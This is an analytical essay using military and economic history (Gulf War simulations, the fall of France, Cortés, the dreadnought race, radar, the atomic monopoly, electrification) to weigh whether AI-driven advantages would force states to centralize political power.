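| Iraqi mistakes | American technology and skill | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
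| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Exposed positions | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| Exposed positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | Same technology, but a straggling formation | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis made both mistakes, they lost 86 vehicles, or 43 for each American one. When they made neither, they lost about 30, which was fewer than the Americans lost. The weapons were the same in both cases. But a defender who made even one of the two mistakes suffered disaster against the full set of American technology, so the standard of skill an army needed had risen steeply. Biddle describes technology as a wedge that drives skilled and unskilled armies apart but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones.

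He concedes that a simulation is less realistic than observation of actual events. The runs also never pair a flawless defence with weaker American technology, so they cannot show how much the thermal sights and aircraft were worth against a skilled opponent. They show only that those advantages would not have kept American losses low.

The Marines are also awkward evidence for Biddle, because if they did so well in old tanks, American skill and Iraqi incompetence may have been enough by themselves. He replies that the Marines benefited indirectly from air supremacy, because it left them facing unmanned tanks. He adds that Israel in 1967 and Britain against the Italians in 1941 had comparable advantages in skill but suffered loss rates at least ten times as high. This is a fairly good argument, though nobody can measure the skill of these armies well enough to be sure the gaps were similar.

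### Do greater resources predict victory?

*Military Power* tests the theory on three campaigns and then with statistics and simulations. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, says the campaigns seem to favour Biddle's opponents, who stress numbers and technology. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with much the same weapons that had produced more than three years of stalemate. In July 1944 the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood, although they attacked with more than a thousand tanks while the whole German army there had fewer than 500. The third campaign was the Gulf War. According to the review, Biddle's theory also did better than its rivals in the statistical tests.

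Biddle's best-known statistical claim is that standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting who wins. The most widely used measure combines the same six quantities, including population and military spending, that Milner and Solstad used. If such measures do no better than chance, m is close to zero when R stands for those resources. But effective power could still matter, because R in the contest formula is supposed to include how well a state uses its resources.

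The political scientist Michael Beckley attributes fighting ability more simply to economic development. He found that in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that income per person was the best single predictor of victory in his 381 battles. But rich countries tend to have better technology, infrastructure and education together, so we cannot tell from income how much of the advantage comes from weapons.

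*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) also challenges the coin-flip claim. It compared wealth, democracy and military capability, and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. The results probably differ partly because they are based on different wars and measures. All such tests are also limited because clearly weaker states often give way without fighting. The wars that do occur are therefore disproportionately ones whose outcome was hard to foresee, and capability will predict those less well than it would predict contests between randomly chosen states.

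This research also bears on political centralization. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, attributed the good military record of democracies largely to education, harmonious relations between soldiers and civilians, and Western culture. Beckley found that once he accounted for economic development, culture and education no longer mattered and democracy made armies less effective. His result is some evidence that centralizing political power could bring a military advantage. But he also cites research showing that when rulers fear their own officers, they purge them, promote loyalists and restrict communication between units, which makes the army worse at fighting. A government that centralizes to protect itself from a coup could therefore reduce its own k.

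### France in 1940

The fall of France shows that an advantage in equipment may be worth little. In May 1940 the French had about 3,200 modern tanks facing Germany, and their allies had several hundred more. Germany attacked with about 2,400, of which some 1,500 were Panzer Is, armed only with machine guns, or Panzer IIs, armed with a light 20-millimetre cannon. The heavy French Char B1 had armour up to 60 millimetres thick and two guns that could destroy any German tank. On 16 May one Char B1 drove into the village of Stonne, knocked out 13 German tanks and left after taking about 140 hits, none of which penetrated its armour.

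French tanks had serious weaknesses too. Many lacked radios, and in most the commander also had to load and fire the turret gun, so he could not watch the battle properly. Germany had the stronger air force at the front, but the French and their allies had far more artillery, and the two sides had broadly similar numbers of soldiers. Nobody comparing only inventories would have predicted a French collapse within six weeks. Most German planners expected a long war of attrition.

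The German plan and the French response to it decided the campaign. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, sent his best mobile forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands, including an army he could have kept in reserve. Germany sent seven of its ten armoured divisions through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which the French thought unsuitable for a rapid tank attack. On 13 May German infantry crossed the river Meuse near Sedan in small boats, with heavy air support, against a weak division of French reservists. A French armoured division arrived the next day, but its corps commander spread it along a defensive line instead of attacking the bridgehead. By 20 May German tanks had reached the Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium.

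Delegated command helped the Germans greatly. Their officers expected subordinates to use their own judgement, and several tank commanders pressed on faster than their superiors wanted. The French army preferred carefully planned battles tightly controlled from above, and Gamelin's headquarters had no radio. But Germany was politically much more centralized than France. Its victory is therefore evidence against centralizing military command in a fast-moving campaign, but we can learn little from it about legislatures.

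But one upset is weak evidence about m. If tank numbers had measured power exactly, France would have had an advantage of about 1.33, and Germany would still have won 43% of the time with m at 1 and 30% with m at 3. The details of the campaign are more informative than the result, because they show French commanders wasting a real advantage.

### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés is perhaps the best precedent for a small group overthrowing a huge state. He had about 400 Spanish soldiers at first and over 1,000 later, against an empire of about 6 million people (Lakeman 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three European conquests, including this one, to argue that a small force with modest advantages in technology and experience can take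 over a much larger society. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Steel armour and swords, horses and crossbows made the Spaniards formidable on open ground, and guns frightened enemies who had never faced them. Yet when the people of Tenochtitlan, the imperial capital, rose against them in June 1520, the Spaniards had to flee by night and lost several hundred men. They survived because Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long fought the empire, took them in.

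Cortés returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and an army of local allies estimated at about 75,000 to 200,000. The allies supplied most of the fighters, as well as food and labour, and Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers of the 13 ships that Cortés used to control the lake around Tenochtitlan. Smallpox had arrived from Cuba with another Spanish expedition. It killed many of Cortés's allies, but it also weakened the city's defence by killing a large part of its population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, before the siege began.

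Any estimate of k depends heavily on whether it counts the allies. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 Spaniards had faced 100,000 defenders without allies. To match them, each Spaniard would have had to be worth 100 opponents if strength rises in proportion to numbers, or 10,000 under the square law. With 100,000 allies, the two sides are about equal even if a Spaniard was worth no more than anyone else. Spanish equipment was certainly worth something, but we cannot tell how much from the outcome. Tlaxcala and its neighbours probably could not have won without the Spaniards, since they had not beaten the empire before, but the Spaniards needed them at least as badly.

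Kokotajlo has a good reply about disease, since one of his other cases did not depend on it. Between 1510 and 1515 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three important Indian Ocean trading ports. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and the local people were not especially vulnerable to European diseases. Portuguese ships with heavy cannon were probably better than anything they met at sea.

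J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, draws a different lesson from Portuguese success. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa between about 1500 and 1750. The Portuguese held ports and sea lanes that the great land empires cared little about. They relied on local allies and deferred to powerful rulers ashore. When Europeans challenged strong states on land, they often lost. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese invasion force, and King Sebastian of Portugal died in the battle. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

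Sharman also doubts that military competition reliably spreads effective methods. Wars are rare and their causes are hard to separate, so states struggle to learn what works, and few disappear because they failed to learn it. This argument directly challenges Dafoe's theory for the centuries before industrialization. It is much less persuasive for the nineteenth century, when Europeans conquered most of Africa and won many battles almost as one-sided as Omdurman.

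### How large k and m have been

Omdurman and 73 Easting show that k can be enormous in a particular battle. But k describes a state's advantage over an otherwise equal rival, and both victories exaggerate what the same weapons would have been worth against such a rival. The Khalifa ruled a much poorer society than Britain and attacked in the way that suited Kitchener best. Saddam Hussein's army was far less skilled than the American one. If Biddle is right, k may be quite modest against a rival of similar wealth and competence, though his simulations do not estimate it.

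For wars as a whole, m may also be lower than these battles suggest. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, and found that the weaker side won about three in ten of them. That implies an m of about 0.5 or less. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a serious contest, centralizing would then have to multiply a state's power by 5.4 to be worthwhile.

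That estimate is probably too low for wars of national survival. In many of Arreguín-Toft's cases, a great power fought far from home for something it could lose without endangering its own survival, as the United States did in Vietnam. In the two world wars, great powers fought each other to exhaustion, and the side with far more people and industry won both times. Chance and generalship can decide a short campaign, such as the six weeks in which Germany outfought France in 1940, but resources count for more when a war lasts for years. By 1945, Germany's tactical skill could not make up for the combined resources of the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Empire.

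None of the victories at Omdurman, in Kuwait or in Mexico came from centralizing political power. Britain and the United States had elected legislatures that could obstruct or bring down their governments, and both countries beat autocrats. Beckley's findings suggest that their wealth may explain those victories better than their institutions do. Even so, anyone who cites these battles as evidence that states must centralize is relying on advantages that decentralized states had.

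People also remember the cases where a weapon seemed decisive and forget most of the rest. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into treating technology as the cause of change without arguing for it. Armies do the same when they study other countries' wars. Chinese military documents on the Gulf War mentioned the quality of personnel, but The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that they neglected superior training and drew mainly technological lessons. People in the later debate about AI have also used the Gulf War as a model of what a technological lead can do.

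Examples of better weapons failing to win wars are easy to find. In 1870 French infantry had a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one, and an early machine gun that their government had developed in secret, but France lost the war within months. Germany's V-2 of 1944 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and no other country had an equivalent. Germany launched about 3,000, but more people died building them as forced labourers than died in the attacks. The missiles did not prevent Germany's defeat.

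Suppose that 5 new weapons in every 100 multiply a state's power by ten and the other 95 add 5%. A history that covered only the famous ones would suggest that k is usually 10, when it is typically 1.05. Nobody has compiled the full list of innovations needed to work out the real proportions, but Dupuy's attempt to list the successes is suggestive. According to the Dupuy Institute, he found only six tactical systems in history, from Alexander the Great's to Germany's in 1940, that combined weapons and tactics well enough to win decisively with small losses. He thought that neither side had a clear technological advantage in most wars, and that only nuclear weapons had changed the balance of power by themselves.

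## How quickly rivals copied or countered new weapons

An enormous advantage matters less if rivals can remove it before they have to fight. They can copy the weapon, find a countermeasure (a weapon, tactic or form of protection that reduces its effect), or avoid the kind of fight in which it is useful. The difference matters to a state that wants to keep decentralized institutions, because catching up by copying a rival's centralization only delays the cost of centralizing, C, while a countermeasure or another way to fight may let the state avoid that cost entirely.

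### HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which made every other battleship seem outdated. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, it could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while its contemporaries could fire four. Its steam turbines let it sustain almost 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for a typical battleship.

Germany needed 34 months to produce an equivalent of Britain's HMS Dreadnought. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* lists the dates of each country's new ships, including battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. Germany began its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907 and completed the Nassau in October 1909. By then Britain had completed eight.

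But the new type also devalued Britain's older fleet, which had been by far the largest in the world. The National Interest's *Dreadnought*, a popular account, puts Britain's lead over foreign navies at 25 first-class battleships before the change and one afterward. Germany had been too far behind to catch up in older battleships, but it could compete in dreadnoughts almost from the start. By the end of 1908, it had nearly as many dreadnoughts built or under construction as Britain.

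| Date | What the figures count | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1908 | Built or building | 10 | 9 |
| September 1909 | Completed | 8 | 0 |
| Spring 1911 | Built or building | 27 | 17 |
| Outbreak of war, 1914 | In possession | 29 | 17 |
| Outbreak of war, 1914 | In service or building | 45 | 26 |
| Battle of Jutland, 1916 | Present at the battle | 37 | 21 |

Germany copied the dreadnought but never built as many as Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, held the common view that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. Under Lanchester's square law, the smaller fleet's ships would each have to be 2.25 times as effective as the opponent's. Tirpitz tried to build better ships than the British, but design improvements delayed four of his first thirteen dreadnoughts by more than a year.

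The naval race is evidence about political centralization because Britain won it even though its government had to persuade Parliament to fund ships each year. Tirpitz had his building programme fixed in law years ahead, so that the German parliament could not easily cut it. In 1908 Britain's Liberal government, which wanted to pay for old-age pensions, ordered only two ships, and Tirpitz concluded that the Liberals would never outbuild him. In 1909, alarmed by exaggerated estimates of German construction, the government ordered eight. It paid for both ships and pensions with new taxes, which set off a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) adds that domestic politics made it increasingly hard for Germany to raise the money to respond. Britain was also richer and needed a smaller army, so its institutions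 do not fully explain the result.

In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross describes the historian John Brooks's argument that Britain blundered by building the ship. Britain had the best shipyards in the world, so it could have let another navy innovate and then quickly outbuilt it. This is a good argument for a leader not to rush, but waiting would probably have delayed rival dreadnoughts by only a few years. The United States laid down its own battleships with a uniform heavy armament the month Britain finished Dreadnought. Britain also couldn't keep the design to itself, because its private yards sold dreadnoughts abroad. By 1910 Brazil had bought one more powerful than the original.

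A weaker navy could also avoid a battle between lines of big ships. In the late nineteenth century, a group of French officers known as the Jeune École, or "young school", proposed attacking British merchant ships with fast cruisers and wearing down the Royal Navy with torpedoes. They hoped to make insurance so expensive that British trade would suffer even if most ships got through. Admiral John Fisher, who was responsible for Dreadnought, wrote in 1904 that torpedo craft and submarines had left the traditional battleship without a purpose.

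Germany eventually fought in much this way. Its battle fleet rarely challenged the British after Jutland, but its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917 alone. Britain's lead in battleships barely helped against them. Britain reduced its losses by sending merchant ships in escorted convoys. The submarine campaign also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

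### Bombers and radar

Between the world wars, many people thought that no countermeasure to the bomber was possible. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." He thought the only defence was to bomb the enemy's cities faster. In 1937 British planners feared that German bombers could kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War.

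Radar made a large difference because fighters no longer had to patrol constantly in the hope of meeting a raid. In February 1935 two British scientists, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins, used reflected radio waves to detect a bomber about eight miles away. By September 1939 about twenty radar stations were watching the coast, and Britain had fighters that could fly at more than 300 miles an hour.

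The system centralized information but delegated many decisions. Radar reports went to a single room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff worked out the position of each raid. Regional commanders chose which squadrons to send, local controllers guided them by radio, and pilots decided how to attack. Between July and October 1940, Germany lost roughly 1,700 aircraft and Fighter Command about 1,000.

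At first, radar was much less useful at night. When Germany began bombing cities at night, it lost only about 1.5% of the aircraft it sent on each raid. Shelters, blackouts and the evacuation of about 1.5 million people at the start of the war probably saved more lives that winter than fighters did. The planners had also assumed that each ton of bombs would cause far more casualties than it did, so countermeasures explain only part of the gap between the 600,000 deaths predicted and the 60,000 that occurred.

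Germany built similar defences, and Allied bombers suffered heavy losses. On 14 October 1943 the United States sent 291 bombers to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60 of them. Most of the bombers got through, as Baldwin had said they would, but an air force that lost a fifth of its aircraft on every raid would be down to a third of its size after five raids. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany. They resumed deep raids in early 1944 with long-range escort fighters, which destroyed much of the German fighter force. Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg one night that March.

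After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, but its evidence gave little support to the pre-war theory that bombing cities would make a country give up. German armaments production roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Bombing lowered morale, but people mostly kept working. Attacks on fuel plants were far more effective, cutting monthly output of synthetic aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. A smaller British survey found that attacks on whole cities had done little to reduce war production, and attributed Germany's economic collapse mainly to attacks on transport. The bombing also forced Germany to keep guns and fighters at home that it badly needed at the front, so production figures understate the damage.

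The bomber's advocates proved largely right after August 1945, when one American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. Defences had worked against conventional bombers because the bombers had to come back many times. If a defence destroys 10% of the attackers on each raid, only 35% are left after ten raids. But if 100 aircraft each carry an atomic bomb, a defence that destroys 90% of them still leaves enough to devastate ten cities. Ballistic missiles later made interception even harder. Governments came to rely on the threat of retaliation, much as Baldwin had recommended.

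### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949. This huge but temporary advantage did not make the Soviet Union submit. In those four years, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and tightened its hold on eastern Europe. It backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

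One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and most of its wartime army had gone home. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might still have overrun western Europe.

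The American monopoly on atomic bombs may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin. It may also have deterred an invasion of western Europe, but there is little evidence that Stalin planned one.

The American nuclear monopoly compelled the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, to build one as fast as possible. Although the country had just lost about 27 million people in the war, it put several hundred thousand workers, many of them prisoners, on the project. Spies supplied the American design. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

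Britain adopted the atomic bomb without giving up parliamentary government. A small group of ministers decided to build it in January 1947 and hid the decision from most of the cabinet. Parliament found out in May 1948, from a brief answer to a question. This centralized political power over one weapon, but the government still had to face elections, and it lost one before Britain's first test in 1952.

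Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although k is probably larger for these weapons than for any others in history. Many of the rest rely on an ally's promise to retaliate for them, and others face no serious threat of invasion, so h in the earlier inequality is low for these states. Building a bomb can also raise h for a time, because a rival may attack the programme before it succeeds, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons research programme in the 1950s, but gave it up and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

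Forgoing nuclear weapons can go badly. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and Russia later invaded it, although Ukraine had never had full control of those weapons. Relying on an ally also makes a state somewhat less independent. A state that wants to be a great power may have less choice. Dafoe argues that having the mature forms of strategic general-purpose technologies is nearly necessary for great-power status. Nuclear weapons are not general-purpose, but all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have them.

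### What makes an innovation hard to copy

Brazil was able to buy a dreadnought within four years of the first one, but few countries can operate a large aircraft carrier a century after its invention. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences with adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires (*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, 2018).

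The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and whether the technology has civilian uses. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them, so no army could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth aircraft are expensive, complex and useful only for war, and rivals have found them unusually hard to copy. The organizational requirement depends on whether an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens its highest-status members.

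The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships, which its admirals had spent their careers commanding. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. A carrier requires more than money, because its crew has to coordinate aircraft, the ship and the rest of a fleet.

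Prussia had a similar advantage in the mid-nineteenth century. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together. Innovations that are expensive but require little reorganization tend to favour states that are already powerful, while those that require a lot of reorganization can let a newer power overtake them.

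Horowitz does not apply the theory to political centralization, but its implications are fairly clear. Abolishing a legislature's power over the budget costs little money, but the organizational change is about as large as it could be, because the legislators, judges, officers and business owners who would lose power are often the people who would have to agree to it. States where few people already hold power could therefore make the change quickly, while established democracies would probably be slow. Slow copying would give democracies time to look for countermeasures, but if centralization did confer a large advantage, the first states to centralize would also keep it for longer.

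Other kinds of centralization, such as economic planning, can be much faster. On 22 May 1940, as German tanks neared the Channel ports, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day that gave the government control over people and property. The government then directed workers into essential jobs and told factories what to make. Parliament had postponed general elections, but it kept sitting and could still bring down the government. Voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945, before the war with Japan ended, and most of the economic controls had gone by the mid-1950s.

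States also copy methods that do not suit them. Horowitz cites research finding that the Irish army, after independence, imitated the armies of stronger countries even where this was against its interests. The spread of centralized institutions would therefore be weak evidence that they worked.

### The long-run record

Great powers have fought few wars with each other, so it helps to look at a much longer period. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They recorded whether each of 373 societies in 35 regions had each of 46 technologies, such as crossbows, chain mail and stone walls. They combined these records into a score for each region at hundred-year intervals and tested what predicted the next century's score.

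The strongest predictors, apart from the region's previous score, included the size of the world's population, closeness to the Silk Routes that connected eastern and western Eurasia, and the spread of iron and cavalry. A larger population has more potential inventors. Trade routes carried knowledge of new weapons and probably also brought societies into competition. Mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe gave farming societies a reason both to copy them by adopting cavalry and to counter them by improving armour, crossbows and fortifications.

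Neither the population and territory of a state nor the sophistication of its government had a detectable effect on the score. Arabia adopted much of the Eurasian package of weapons around 300 CE, when its states were fairly small, as it became more involved in trade with the Persian and Roman empires. The measure of size also included the number of levels in a society's administrative and military hierarchies, so the study provides no evidence that more elaborate hierarchies helped societies get better weapons. However, a state can have many levels of officials without being very centralized.

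The study by Turchin and colleagues is much weaker evidence that competition compels adoption. It did not separate invention, copying and conquest. If an empire conquered a region and brought its own weapons, the region's score rose just as it would have if the inhabitants had copied them. The study also measured which weapons people had, not how well they used them. Its hundred-year steps are far too long to show how much a lead of three or four years was worth.

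### How a short-lived advantage changes the threshold

The threshold calculation can account for how long an advantage lasts. In the running example, L is 100, C is 2 and h is 10%. Suppose that h covers ten years and a contest is equally likely in any year. If a centralized rival's advantage lasts only three years, the chance of a contest in that time is 3%, which is below the 4% minimum, so no advantage is large enough to justify centralizing for the whole decade. An advantage that lasted only as long as Britain's monopoly of completed dreadnoughts would also be too short. If the advantage lasted five years, the chance would be 5%, and k would have to be at least 9 if m is 1, or 2.08 if m is 3.

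If a state could centralize for three years and then return to its old institutions, and the cost were proportional to time, C would fall from 2 to 0.6 and the required k would be 2.33 when m is 1, the same as for a permanent advantage. The same figure applies to a state that expects to copy its rival in three years anyway, because refusing would spare it only three years of the cost. Britain's experience after 1945 shows that emergency controls can be temporary, but a ruler who has gained command of the police and the army may be less willing to give it up.

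The assumption that war is equally likely every year may be badly wrong, because a state that knows its advantage will soon disappear has a reason to use it before then. If the whole 10% risk of war falls within the three years of the rival's lead, the lead's short duration does not reduce that risk, and the required k is again 2.33.

Austria had not countered Prussia's breech-loading rifle when the two countries went to war in 1866. Prussian infantry could reload the rifle lying down and fire it about four times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. Austrian officers had seen it in use two years earlier, when they fought beside Prussia against Denmark, but their army still relied on bayonet charges. Prussia also had a better general staff and more railway lines to the front. It won the decisive battle, Königgrätz, less than three weeks after the fighting began. Austria adopted breech-loaders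 the following year but never regained its position in Germany.

Britain had more time to respond to the bomber. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war with Germany seemed imminent, it had only five working radar stations and a handful of squadrons with modern fighters. Had war begun then, German bombers would have had to fly from Germany, which would have limited the damage. By the summer of 1940, when they could use airfields in France, Britain had spent five years building the air defence system that stopped them.

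## How fast an economic advantage turns into power

A rival that pulls ahead through economic growth usually gives other states longer to respond than the five years Britain spent preparing for bombers. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 2% a year while the other uses AI to grow at 3%, the 3% economy becomes twice as large as the other after about 71 years. With AI-driven growth of 7% a year, this takes 14.5 years, and with 30% it takes 2.9.

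| Growth of the faster economy | Years to become 1.33 times as large | Twice as large | 2.33 times as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29 | 71 | 87 | 236 |
| 7% | 5.9 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 48 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

In the running example, with a 10% chance of a serious contest, an advantage of a factor of 1.33 justified matching a rival when m was 3, and a factor of 2.33 did when m was 1. A government has at least a generation to decide what to do if AI adds one percentage point to growth, but only one to four years if it adds 28 points.

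These figures are calculated as if power were proportional to output, which is only roughly true. They also compare a state that uses AI with one that refuses it, so they do not measure the advantage gained by centralizing.

### Steam, railways and electricity

Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across the economy and get most of the gains after reorganizing other things around them. AI is probably another. The earlier ones took decades to make their users much richer.

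James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) found that steam added very little to British growth before 1830 and added the most between 1850 and 1875. For the same power, Watt's engine burned about two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the 1850s, so water remained cheaper for many mills.

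Computers and related equipment added 0.68 percentage points to yearly growth in the United States between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added even at its peak. A country that gained that much and kept the technology to itself would need about a century to become twice as large as a rival that started at the same size.

Railways spread faster. By 1855 Britain's railways were worth 30% of its annual output, and Crafts found that they had an appreciable effect on growth. For the United States, the economic historian Robert Fogel compared the cost of moving farm produce by rail in 1890 with the cost of moving it by water and wagon, and found a difference of roughly 3% of national output. He concluded in 1964 that railways had not contributed overwhelmingly to what the American economy could produce. Critics replied that he had underestimated what canals would have cost to run with all that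 extra traffic. But even if the true figure were three times as large, the country would have been only about a tenth poorer without railways.

A technology can matter more in war than its effect on output suggests. Railways helped Prussia defeat Austria in 1866, though they could hardly have made Prussia much richer than Austria by then.

Thomas Edison had a practical electric lamp in 1879. By 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. The effect on productivity then came quickly. American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for some thirty years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that it grew by more than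 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

The delay came largely from the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant and stop one department without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts.

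But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to replace it. Many waited until the 1920s, when power from regional grids was cheap and investment was booming. David and Wright attribute what followed partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to choose workers carefully and keep them.

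Companies can give their staff an AI chatbot in a day, but they may need years to redesign jobs around it, and meanwhile the old way of working still makes money.

### Which countries gain most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through many American industries, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American companies put computers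 to wider use and Japan fell back.

Other explanations are possible. The United States had far more land and people than Germany, and Japan had a financial crash in the early 1990s. The cases are still good evidence that leading in the most admired industry is not enough.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the same reasoning to armed forces. On this view, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes would build slowly for AI. Electricity improved a navy's searchlights, guns and communications, and the factories that supplied it, but each use needed its own equipment and trained people. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

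Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces gain most from a technology like electricity if they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia's armed forces sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned that army's marching orders from unprotected messages and captured about 100,000 men.

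Russia did much better with submarines, which depend less on a broad industrial base, so general backwardness probably doesn't fully explain its trouble with electricity. This is only one case, and the comparison is imperfect because Russia relied on German engines for its submarines.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But the delay may be getting shorter, since Crafts put it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. If it halved again, to 20 years, the effects would arrive in the early 2030s. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the delay will be 40 years again.

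### Two forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Some forecasters expect AI to break with this record. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. For most of history, he argues, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI and robots could do all the work people do, a society could turn its output directly into more workers, and the loop would start again.

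Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, asks what this would do to the balance between countries. Today two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson suggests that after full automation, a larger economy would grow faster because it was larger. In the simplest version, where Y is output and c is a constant,

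growth rate = c × Y

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one economy is twice as large as another. If the larger starts out growing at 4% a year and the smaller at 2%, the larger will be six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so growth must depart from the formula before then, but by that time the smaller economy may be economically irrelevant.

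Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. He says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

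That comparison looks generous. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. Britain therefore took 170 years to roughly triple its output relative to everyone else's. The same relative gain would raise the United States' share to about half.

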